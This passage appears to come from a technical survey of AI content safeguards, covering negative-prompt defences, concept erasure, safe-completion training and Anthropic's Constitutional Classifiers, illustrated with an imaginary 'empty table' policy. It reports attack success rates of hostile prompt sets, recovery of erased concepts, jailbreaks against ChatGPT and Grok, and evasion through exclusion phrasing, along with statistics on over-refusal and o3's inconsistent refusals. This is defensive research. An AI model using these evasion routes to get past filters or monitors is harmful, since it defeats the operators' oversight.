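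AWS reports much better figures for Nova Canvas, which blocked 98.8% of harmful prompts and allowed 98.1% of harmless ones in an internal test. On the same million requests, those rates would produce 988 true alarms and 18,981 false ones. But the harmless prompts in the test were common nouns and short phrases, so the false-alarm rate may be different for users' real prompts.

The value of extending a filter to exclusions depends on how many harmful requests use them. A filter's 95% catch rate may have been measured only on affirmative requests. If 200 of 1,000 harmful requests are exclusions and the filter misses all of them, it catches 95% of the other 800, or 760. Extending it to catch exclusions equally well would add 190 catches, with about 53 false alarms for each additional catch.

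The operator can reduce the number of false alarms by applying the stricter check only to requests that contain an exclusion. A filled negative prompt field is easy to detect, and so are words such as "without" and "avoid". If 5% of harmless requests contain one of these, doubling the false-alarm rate for that group alone adds about 500 false alarms instead of 9,990. That is fewer than three for each of the 190 additional catches.

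## Negative guidance used as a safeguard

A request that gets past the input filter still goes through the sampler. On a hosted service, the operator controls the sampler and can add its own exclusions, which steer every image away from forbidden content whatever the user typed.

### A fixed negative prompt

The simplest method attaches the same negative prompt, a list of unsafe concepts, to every request. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a list of 20 entries, such as "violence" and "drug use". Their test set, I2P, contains 4,703 prompts by real users, collected by searching an online gallery for pictures related to seven kinds of inappropriate content. Two automatic classifiers judged 39% of the images inappropriate without the negative prompt and 18% with it. A toxicity filter on the prompts would have stopped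 few of these requests, since Perspective rated only 1.5% of them as toxic.

The negative prompt also affects harmless images, and Schramowski and colleagues found that it always changed the picture significantly. It also takes up the field where users would otherwise enter their own exclusions.

Negative guidance can still fail, and *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) traces one kind of failure to the guidance rule itself. The rule starts from the network's prediction for the negative prompt and adds the amplified difference between the user prompt's prediction and that one. If the two predictions are almost the same, the difference is close to zero and only the negative prompt's prediction remains, so the sampler draws what the operator listed as forbidden. The paper calls this guidance collapse, which can happen even if the user's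 prompt never names the forbidden thing. The distance between the two predictions fell below 1.0 with a probability of 39% for prompts designed to defeat safeguards, compared with 10% for ordinary prompts.

The results varied by subject. On three versions of Ring-A-Bell, a set of hostile prompts, a negative prompt against nudity cut the share of violating images from 85–94% to 18–35%. A negative prompt against violence cut it only from 99.6% to 94.8%. The nudity prompt listed eight terms and the violence prompt listed two, which may explain part of the gap. Jain and colleagues also warn that automatic detection of violence is unreliable.

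Like Liu and colleagues' NOT operator, their remedy starts from the empty prompt instead of the negative one. When the two predictions coincide, the sampler generates an image as if it had no prompt. A second correction deliberately triggers this fallback by pulling the predictions together when they are already close. For violence, the share of violating images fell to 50.0%. On the newer FLUX.1-dev, the share for nudity fell from over 82% to between 3% and 9%.

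### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues wanted a defence that would leave most of the picture alone. At each step of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), the network makes three predictions: one with the empty prompt, one with the user's prompt and one with the list of unsafe concepts. The sampler then subtracts an extra term, γ, inside the usual bracket:

guided prediction = e_empty + w(e_prompt − e_empty − γ)

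γ = μ(e_unsafe − e_empty)

The factor μ determines where in the image the safeguard acts. SLD compares the user's prediction with the unsafe one number by number. Where e_prompt − e_unsafe is at or above a threshold λ, μ is zero and the safeguard has no effect. Below the threshold, μ equals the size of the difference multiplied by a scale s, up to a maximum of 1. (The published formula has "max" where the text describes this cap.) At the medium setting, s is 1,000, so any difference of 0.001 or more reaches the cap, and μ works almost like an on/off switch.

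Suppose a prediction consists of two numbers, one for a table and one for how bare it is, and the imaginary platform lists "an empty table" as unsafe. The empty prompt gives (1, 1), the user's prompt gives (3, 2) and the unsafe concept gives (2, 3). With w = 7.5 and a small threshold:

- No safeguard: (16, 8.5)
- "An empty table" as an ordinary negative prompt: (9.5, −4.5)
- SLD: (16, −6.5)

Both defences push the image away from bareness, but the negative prompt also weakens the table. SLD does not change the table number because the prediction for the user's prompt exceeds the prediction for the unsafe concept there by more than the threshold.

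SLD also doesn't intervene during an initial warm-up period. The sampler settles the overall composition in the early steps, so a later start confines the changes to details. A momentum term strengthens the correction wherever the correction keeps pushing in the same direction. Momentum builds up during the warm-up so that SLD can still correct large areas of unsafe content once it starts.

| Defence | Warm-up steps (of about 50) | Threshold λ | Scale s | Inappropriate images on I2P |
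|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 39% |
| Fixed negative prompt | – | – | – | 18% |
| SLD, weak | 15 | 0 | 200 | 29% |
| SLD, medium | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 19% |
| SLD, strong | 7 | 0.025 | 2,000 | 13% |
| SLD, maximum | 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 9% |

Schramowski and colleagues conclude that negative prompting works less well than SLD, but this is true only of SLD's two strongest settings. They also observe that the maximum setting often changes the image about as much as a negative prompt. SLD's real advantage is that an operator can choose a milder setting and keep more of the original image. The remaining 9% may be mostly false alarms, because the classifiers wrongly flag acceptable images at about that rate.

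These results come from prompts that people wrote without trying to defeat SLD. On the Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity, Jain and colleagues found that SLD's medium setting let through 88% to 93%, about the same as no defence, and the maximum setting let through 23% to 42%.

### Removing an unsafe subspace from the prompt

SAFREE (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) edits the prompt's vectors before they reach the image network. The operator first lists phrases for the unwanted concept. The vectors for these phrases define a subspace, which contains all their weighted sums.

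SAFREE then looks for the tokens that pull the prompt towards this subspace. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the vectors of the others and measures how far the average lies from the subspace. If leaving out "bare" moves the prompt further away, "bare" was pulling it closer. SAFREE flags a token when this distance is more than 1% above the average distance for the other tokens, and replaces its vector p with:

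p_safe = P_I(I − P_C)p

I − P_C removes the unwanted part of the vector, as in DeRO, the method for repairing negated prompts. If the unsafe subspace is a single direction and the token's vector is (3, 4), with the 3 along the unsafe direction, the result is (0, 4). P_I then moves the vector back into the space that the prompt's own vectors span, so the generator receives something like an ordinary prompt.

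SAFREE uses the edited vectors in only some of the sampling steps. A formula sets the number of steps according to how much the edit changed the prompt, and with the published setting it gives between five and nine. During those steps, SAFREE also dampens some of the coarse features of the partly formed image.

Yoon and colleagues report that replacing flagged tokens with blanks blocked about as many hostile prompts as SAFREE but gave slightly worse pictures. SAFREE needs no training and also works on newer models. With Stable Diffusion 3, it reduced the share of prompts that succeeded in P4D, another set of hostile prompts, from 71.5% to 27.1%.

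Reported attack success rates against SAFREE differ widely, even on prompt sets with the same name. Yoon and colleagues found that 11.4% of Ring-A-Bell prompts still succeeded, while Jain and colleagues measured 36% to 56%. The two teams used different versions of the prompts and may have set their nudity detectors differently, so no single percentage is a reliable estimate of how SAFREE would perform on a real service.

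SAFREE probably also inherits the text encoder's poor handling of negation, so it may, like an embedding filter, find nothing to remove from "a dining table with no plates, cutlery or food".

### A negative prompt written during sampling

A fixed list has to anticipate everything that might go wrong. Chang, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Dynamic VLM-Guided Negative Prompting for Diffusion Models*, a paper for a workshop at the NeurIPS conference, instead have a vision-language model write the negative prompt while the picture forms. Their method, VL-DNP, works as follows:

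1. The sampler begins removing noise, guided only by the user's prompt.
2. At ten of the 50 steps, most of them early, it estimates the finished picture by subtracting all the predicted noise at once.
3. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B inspects this estimate and briefly names any inappropriate content in it.
4. The sampler uses those words as the negative prompt until the next inspection.

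Chang and colleagues found that the model could often recognise objects in the early estimates despite the blur. Its negative prompts can be narrower than a general list, and it can drop a term once the object has disappeared. Koulischer and colleagues' dynamic negative guidance instead adjusts the strength of a negative prompt but keeps its wording.

VL-DNP was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the table, the Ring-A-Bell, P4D and UnlearnDiff columns show the share of hostile prompts that still produced nudity. The last two columns show CLIP score and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for 100 ordinary captions. A higher CLIP score means the pictures match their prompts better, and a lower FID is better.

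| Defence and negative guidance scale | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiff | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 96.0% | 69.7% | 0.312 | – |
| Fixed prompt, 7.5 | 20.0% | 29.8% | 20.4% | 0.313 | 107.3 |
| Fixed prompt, 15 | 0.0% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.296 | 136.1 |
| Fixed prompt, 20 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.277 | 152.5 |
| VL-DNP, 7.5 | 49.5% | 49.7% | 31.0% | 0.312 | 8.0 |
| VL-DNP, 15 | 8.4% | 22.5% | 9.9% | 0.311 | 12.9 |
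| VL-DNP, 20 | 1.1% | 11.3% | 8.5% | 0.311 | 15.3 |
| VL-DNP, 25 | 3.2% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 0.311 | 15.1 |
| SAFREE | 45.3% | 37.7% | 22.5% | 0.315 | 104.3 |

At the same guidance scale, the fixed negative prompt blocks a larger share of hostile prompts than VL-DNP in nearly every case. Chang and colleagues write that at least one VL-DNP setting beats every fixed setting, but their own figures contradict this. The fixed prompt at a scale of 15 lets through 5.3% of P4D prompts, and no VL-DNP setting gets below 8.6%.

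VL-DNP affects ordinary pictures much less than the fixed prompt does. At a scale of 20, its CLIP score is almost the same as with no defence, while the fixed prompt's falls from 0.312 to 0.277. The difference in FID is even larger. There is no FID for the undefended model, which suggests that Chang and colleagues compared the other pictures with its output instead of with real photographs. If so, FID here measures how much each defence changes ordinary pictures, and VL-DNP changes them very little, presumably because the vision-language model usually finds nothing to exclude. However, a hundred pictures is a very small sample for FID.

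The inspections are slow. Generating an image took 29.7 seconds with VL-DNP, compared with 8.0 with no defence, 12.0 with a fixed prompt and 9.0 with SAFREE. Chang and colleagues suggest using a smaller vision-language model or fewer inspections to reduce the time.

VL-DNP is particularly attractive for requests made by exclusion because, like an output filter, it evaluates the picture rather than the wording. If a user of the imaginary platform excludes plates, cutlery, food and flowers, the vision-language model could detect a bare table forming and add "bare table" to the exclusions. The sampler would then steer away from both the objects and a table without them. Chang and colleagues did not test such a case, and the resulting picture is hard to predict.

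### Training a model on negative guidance

All of these defences act during sampling and leave the model's weights unchanged. Concept erasure changes the weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept. One method, Erased Stable Diffusion, uses negative guidance as its teacher. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, keep a frozen copy of the original model and use it to compute a target:

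target = e_empty − η(e_concept − e_empty)

A second copy of the model is then trained to output this target when its prompt names the concept. In a toy case where the empty prompt gives (1, 1) and "an empty table" gives (2, 3), the target at η = 1 is (0, −1). After training, asking for an empty table steers the model away from one. The method needs only the concept's name, because the model generates its own half-finished training pictures.

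Training only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, erases a concept mainly when it is named in the prompt, which suits erasing a named artist's style. For nudity, Gandikota and colleagues trained the other layers, because a picture can contain nudity that isn't mentioned in its prompt.

On the I2P prompts, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and the erased model produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 GPU-hours to retrain from scratch on filtered data, still produced 417.

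Stronger erasure does more damage to unrelated content. At η = 1, the method removed 83% of nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of unrelated objects by 7%. At η = 10, it removed 92% and lowered accuracy by 34%. *Obliviate* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it used negative guidance as a training target for image generators that work like language models.

Some concepts are also hard to erase. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, each from a separate model, a classifier's average accuracy on the erased kind fell from 78.2% to 12.6%. But the classifier still recognised churches 54.2% of the time, and the model had sometimes removed only their crosses.

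Petsiuk and Saenko found in 2024 that users could recover erased concepts if they controlled how the sampler combines several prompts. This contradicts Gandikota and colleagues' claim that users could not get around erasure even with access to the weights. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) points out that researchers have also paid little attention to whether erasure survives later fine-tuning, which anyone with the weights can do.

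### Conflicts between kinds of harm

Operators usually want to prevent several kinds of harm at once. *When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, CVPR 2026) shows that putting them all on one list of concepts to avoid can badly weaken the defence. The researchers ran SLD at its maximum setting on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 500 sexual prompts and 500 violent ones, and changed only the list. The table gives the share of harmful images.

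| Concepts to avoid | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| The matching category only | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| Hate only | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

SLD lost most of its effect on sexual prompts when all seven categories were on the list. When it steered away from hate alone, results on those prompts were slightly worse than with no defence.

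This happens because each category has its own direction, and the directions can partly cancel. Suppose avoiding one kind of harm takes a push of (−2, 0) and avoiding another takes (1, −2). Their average is (−0.5, −1), which keeps a quarter of the first push and half of the second. SLD puts the words for all the categories into one text instead of averaging, but Xiang and colleagues measured the combined direction and found that it also retained little of the direction for sexual content.

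The supplement to *When Safety Collides* repeats the test under other conditions. With SAFREE, 32.6% of sexual prompts produced harmful images when the list held only the matching category, and 63.0% did when it held all seven. With SLD on Stable Diffusion 3, the rates were 7.8% and 18.2%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a longer, more specific list of words lowered the rate with all seven categories from 48.8% to 25.8%, so the size of the problem depends partly on how the list is worded.

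Erasure can have the same problem. When Xiang and colleagues trained Erased Stable Diffusion to erase the whole list as one concept, the share of harmful images on I2P fell only from 42.2% to 42.0%.

In their solution, the sampler computes a separate direction for each category at every step, finds the one closest to the direction of the user's prompt, and steers away from that one alone. With SLD, this reduced harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8% on a broader set of prompts. Having GPT-4o choose the category in advance gave 12.3% on the same set but did worse than plain SLD on another, perhaps because the choice can't change as the image develops. The network has to run once per category, so with seven categories an image took 10.3 seconds instead of 4.0.

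Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared defences aimed at one category with defences aimed at all seven, using 60 prompts per category. Targeting all seven at once lowered the average share of safe images from 54.5% to 41.9% for SAFREE but raised it from 39.5% to 44.3% for SLD's maximum setting.

The two studies' results conflict less than this suggests. SLD's average rose because of gains on self-harm, shocking content and harassment. Xiang and colleagues tested only sexual and violent prompts, and on those SLD did worse with the merged list in both studies, although the drop in the newer study was only four or five prompts per category.

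The studies also count failures differently. Kil and colleagues found that common detectors often pass images that have collapsed into noise, so a defence can score well by ruining images. They had a vision-language model sort images into safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and irrelevant, and it agreed with human annotators 82.6% of the time. With RECE, another erasure method, one set of hostile prompts produced no fully unsafe images, but 45.6% of the images were irrelevant.

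Kil and colleagues' own method pairs each unsafe concept with a safe alternative and steers the affected region towards it. The method scored 73.6% with separate categories and 73.1% with all seven. Giving the sampler a target as well as something to avoid seems sensible, and Liu and colleagues did the same when they paired every NOT with a positive description.

### Adding negative guidance to an erased model

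An operator might run SLD or SAFREE on a model that has already had a concept erased, expecting two defences to be stronger than one. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shin, Na and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the same NeurIPS workshop as VL-DNP, tested this combination. The concepts had been erased with DUO, a method that learns from pairs of unsafe and safe pictures.

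Erasure trains a model to stop responding to words such as "nudity". Putting those words in a negative prompt then has little effect, because the model no longer associates them with the unwanted content. The model may still be able to generate that content from other inputs.

Shin and colleagues therefore looked for an input that still works. They used concept inversion, which keeps the erased model's weights fixed and adjusts a text vector until the model's noise predictions fit a set of pictures of the unwanted concept. The resulting vector needn't correspond to any word. Other researchers had developed the technique to recover erased concepts, but Shin and colleagues used it as a defence by making the vector the negative prompt.

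The table shows the share of hostile or high-risk prompts that each defence stopped, at two strengths of erasure for each subject.

| Erased model | Alone | SLD, ordinary words | SLD, inverted vector | SAFREE, ordinary words | SAFREE, inverted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, stronger erasure | 92.6% | 93.7% | 97.9% | 84.2% | 96.8% |
| Nudity, lighter erasure | 44.2% | 48.4% | 93.7% | 56.8% | 94.7% |
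| Violence, stronger erasure | 60.7% | 56.0% | 62.0% | 54.0% | 74.0% |
| Violence, lighter erasure | 18.7% | 58.0% | 76.0% | 57.3% | 83.3% |

"Ineffective" in the paper's title is too strong. In the full results, which cover 16 combinations of erased model and guidance method, guidance with ordinary words raised protection in 11, sometimes by a lot, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in four. An operator therefore can't safely assume that adding a second layer will do no harm.

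The inverted vector beat ordinary words in all 16 combinations. In every combination, it also moved the pictures further from what the original model would have produced, so part of the gain may come from heavier intervention. Shin and colleagues needed a collection of harmful pictures and about 15 minutes of computing for each erased model, although a vector from one erased model also worked well on others with the same base model.

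### Who controls the sampler

These defences suit a hosted service, where users send a prompt and receive a picture. Jain and colleagues assume that an attacker on such a service can try any prompt but cannot see the weights or change how the sampler works. An operator gives up some control over sampling if it lets users weight and combine several prompts, as the work on recovering erased concepts shows.

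When the weights are public, users run the sampler themselves. SLD, SAFREE and VL-DNP are extra code around an unchanged model, so a user can leave them out. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues found a public website that offered Stable Diffusion, apparently without the safety checker that the model's developers had supplied.

Erasure is harder to switch off because it is part of the file people download. But if the developer has already published the original weights, anyone who wants the erased concept can still use them.

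## Checking outputs and reasoning about intent

An operator that runs a model on its own servers can check each picture or answer before the user sees it, without having to interpret the exclusion in the request.

### How far an output filter is independent of wording

Two probabilities determine how often prohibited output reaches a user:

share of requests that end in a violation = P(model produces prohibited output) × P(filter misses it)

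The wording of a request can greatly change the first probability, but it has no direct effect on the second if the filter checks only the output.

An output filter doesn't process the request, but the request's wording can still affect how many violations the filter catches, because different requests may lead to different kinds of prohibited picture. Suppose the platform's filter catches 95% of bare tables but only 60% of tables with the faint outline of a half-removed plate, and the policy forbids both. If affirmative requests produce only bare tables, the filter catches 95% of violations. If exclusion requests produce the two kinds equally often, it catches 77.5%. Developers should therefore test an output filter on pictures made from exclusion requests.

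Some harms also depend on context that the output doesn't contain. A filter that checks only the answer "carrying off the plates and folding up the cloth" can't distinguish a warning from an instruction. The pictures in the Guardian's test of hijab removal would look unobjectionable without the original photograph.

### Safe-completion training

Developers can also apply the same principle during training by rewarding a model for safe answers rather than for correctly refusing unsafe requests. OpenAI calls this safe-completion training and introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025.

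*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in the earlier method, refusal training, which teaches a model to fully answer requests it judges safe and decline those it judges unsafe. The researchers gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two versions of a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. Both asked for the same information, but o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the details even when given the version o3 had answered, and offered general safety guidance instead.

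In the first of two stages of safe-completion training, developers give a model a prompt together with the relevant safety policy, record its reasoning and answer, and discard unsafe answers. They then train a new model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The examples show full answers to harmless requests and general answers, without operational detail, to restricted ones. When no part of a request is safe to fulfil, the model should decline and suggest alternatives.

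In the second stage, the model writes its own answers, and two other models score each one from 0 to 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The invented scores below show how the formula would rank four answers to a host who asks the platform's assistant how to stop guests from clearing the table too early.

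| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Signs that a guest is about to clear the table | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| The same signs, with slightly too much detail | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| A full procedure for clearing the table | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a serious violation. If the developers added them instead, the full procedure would score 1.00, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.10. But multiplying does not strictly rule out violations. In this example, the highest-scoring answer slightly violates the policy, because its extra helpfulness outweighs the small penalty. How often this happens depends on how heavily the safety model penalizes borderline answers.

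OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score. Under the old policy for questions about crime, the model was supposed to refuse anything that sought or closely resembled advice for wrongdoing. The new policy bases the decision on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. If a user asks what methods car thieves use, the model can now give a broad overview of well-known ones. But if the user states a harmful purpose, the model should refuse to give even general information, so the wording of a request still affects the response.

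### Comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues compared the models within two pairs. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training, while those in the other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differ in many ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times. A reasoning model labelled each prompt as benign, dual-use (possibly harmful, depending on the detail in the answer) or malicious. It then graded whether each answer was safe and, if so, how helpful it was on a scale from 1 to 4.

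| Kind of prompt | Controlled pair: effect of safe-completion training | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | Safety 9 percentage points higher, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, over 1 point more helpful | Safety 10 percentage points higher, more helpful |

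The controlled pair is the better evidence about the training method. It suggests that the method improves safety on dual-use prompts, but the 10-point gain on malicious prompts may come largely from other differences between o3 and GPT-5. On malicious prompts about crime, the controlled model was slightly less safe than its refusal-trained counterpart, although Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

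The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts also partly reflects the grading scale. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety information scores 2, and a suitable alternative can score 3. A model that replaces "I can't help with that" with a few suggestions will therefore gain a point or more without doing anything the user asked for.

Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness.

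The graders and the reward models both came from OpenAI, so a model might have learned to produce answers that the graders would score highly. A check by outside reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy reduces this concern. Three to five reviewers compared the answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

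Requests phrased as eliminations are often dual-use, so these results are encouraging for questions about what to avoid. However, the study did not group prompts by wording and gives no separate result for exclusions. A contrastive instruction may be a harder test, because a directly helpful answer has to include an unacceptable example in some form.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has put more effort into separate classifiers that monitor a model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of them, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. They were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, especially when a single strategy could extract answers to most questions in the field.

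The classifiers learn from a "constitution", a list, in ordinary language, of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers that fit each category. The developers then vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them in known ways, and add harmless conversations. The permitted categories are meant to limit over-refusal. One covers explanations of the properties of household chemicals, which a user needs in order to know what not to mix.

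After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer immediately. The classifier has to work from partial text because users see the answer as the model writes it, and the operator can't take back what users have already read.

Sharma and colleagues first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a strategy that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success was caused by a fault in the surrounding software, which continued to release text after the classifier had flagged it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that the prototype refused too many harmless requests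 and required a lot of computing power.

An improved version of the classifiers, which covered chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts that were not used in training. Without them, the model refused 14% of the same attempts. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

### Judging the answer together with the request

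The original output classifier did not have access to the user's request, and some harmful answers look innocent without it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. It assesses the request first, then assesses the request and the answer together as the answer is generated.

An exchange classifier costs more because it applies a larger model to the output. The researchers reduced the cost by screening every exchange with a cheap classifier and sending only suspicious ones to an expensive one:

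average cost = cost of first check + (share escalated × cost of second check)

In their first version, the cheap classifier cost a third as much as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of traffic, which gives an average of 0.43 times the cost of the expensive check. The final version starts with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the protected model has already computed:

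probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability. This calculation takes almost no compute. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the scores from the probe and the more compute-intensive classifier.

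During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens so that one alarming word would not cause a whole answer to be flagged. This matters for warnings, which often have to name the danger. Even so, the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

Testers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning strategies that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

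| System | Computing cost relative to the first row | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

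The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are very small. At the first row's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be luck. The evidence that judging the request and answer together helps is stronger. The last three systems all do this, and testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on them, compared with about 19 expected at the first row's rate. The comparison is still imperfect because the researchers changed the protected model, the questions and the rewards between some of the tests.

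No tester in the programme found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the final system. Experts outside the programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find such strategies against the version with two classifiers in sequence.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of that reduction did not come from judging exchanges. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the system monitored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. That rate is far lower than most general moderation filters would produce, but the classifiers cover a much narrower subject. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation required.

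An exchange classifier seems well suited to elimination phrasing because it can use the question to interpret a list of things to avoid. But its verdict then also depends on how the question is worded, so it may treat a detailed answer as harmless if the user presents a request for instructions as a request for a warning. A developer could test this by pairing one fixed answer with several versions of the request and checking whether the verdict changes. If the answer contains a usable procedure, the classifier should block it in every pairing.

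### Layered checks on images

Of the safety layers OpenAI describes for ChatGPT Images 2.5, the one most like an exchange classifier checks an uploaded photograph and the requested edit together. This lets the safeguards account for what the edit would remove.

In OpenAI's test with prompts written to produce violations, the larger differences were between kinds of harm. The table covers GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst. The last column shows the number of blocked prompts divided by the number of prompts that did not end in a safe image.

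| Policy area | Safe image | Blocked | Violating image shown | Share of the unsafe remainder blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99.4% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96.2% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 93.8% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78.1% |

The safeguards missed a much larger share of wrongdoing than of sexual content, probably because nudity is visible in a picture, while a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look ordinary. The samples are small, and the wrongdoing figures are consistent with about seven violating images from 245 prompts. The last column may also overstate the system's performance, because some blocked prompts might have produced safe images. OpenAI warns that its automated labels can be wrong, which affects both the filter and its evaluation.

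The companion model, GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, showed a violating image for 1.41% of all the prompts, compared with 1.09% for Sunburst. OpenAI did not report results for each layer separately, so readers can't tell from the card whether the output check compensates for exclusions that the input check misses.

OpenAI's system card for Sora 2, a video generator, describes additional checks on frames from the finished video, transcripts of its sound and written descriptions of its scenes. A written description might help with exclusions, because the model describing the scene may write "an empty table" where the user wrote "a table with no plates". But it may write only "a wooden table in a sunny room", since captions seldom mention what is missing. The filter should therefore examine the picture as well as its description.

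These layers reduce violations but do not eliminate them. In July 2026, before OpenAI released Images 2.5, the Axios article *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that researchers at the security company Mindgard had obtained prohibited images from both ChatGPT and Grok with a prompt that never explicitly requested them. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, so the figures for version 2.5 no longer describe the company's newest image system.

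### Reasoning about intent

A safeguard can also reason about a request before deciding whether to allow it. "Intent" can mean the user's purpose or the result they are asking for. A system can often work out the requested result even though it can rarely verify the purpose. For example, a request that excludes everything on a dining table asks for an empty table, whether the user is a furniture dealer or someone testing the filter.

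OpenAI appears to value reasoning about intent. In its card for Images 2.5, it writes that the safety monitor learned to reason about "prompt intent and content policies", while in the card for version 2.0 it mentions only content policies. The older monitor may have considered intent too. Version 2.5 did not show significantly fewer violating images, and OpenAI changed other parts of the system at the same time.

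Reasoning does not guarantee consistent decisions. OpenAI had trained o3 to reason about its safety policies, yet o3 treated one version of the fireworks question as a technical calculation and the other as a dangerous request. GPT-5, which was trained with a different reward but was also a stronger model, answered more cautiously.

In a controlled comparison on a small Llama model, Na found no gain in moderation accuracy from step-by-step reasoning. On a second base model, T5, reasoning lowered the average F1 score from 80.02 to 72.97, although Na suspects the drop is partly due to how that kind of model generates text.

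Na also applied a simple classifier to the reasoning guard's internal activations. It estimated the probability of a harmful verdict at 0.67 both near the beginning of the reasoning and at the end, which is further evidence that the verdict is set before the reasoning is written. Generating the reasoning made the guard about 100 times as expensive to run as LeanGuard.

These results cover small models that learned to imitate written reasoning, and Na explicitly leaves out other methods, such as letting a model use more computation on difficult cases. Reasoning did help in two kinds of test involving negation: with it, Grok 4.1 answered negated dilemmas more consistently and GPT-OSS-20B followed word bans more often. Reasoning may therefore help a guard with exclusions even if it adds nothing elsewhere, but this needs a direct test.

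An operator could reserve reasoning, like a stricter filter, for requests that contain an exclusion. If these make up 5% of traffic and reasoning costs 100 times as much as the ordinary check, the average cost per request rises to about six times that of the ordinary check alone, compared with about 101 times if reasoning ran on every request.

### Restating a request before filtering it

Many filters recognise affirmative requests more reliably than exclusions, so an operator could use a language model to turn exclusions into affirmative descriptions. The model would read the prompt, the negative prompt and any uploaded picture, then describe the expected result in plain terms. For the prompt "a dining table" and the negative prompt "plates, cutlery, food, flowers", it would write "a bare dining table". The input filter would then check this description as well as the original request.

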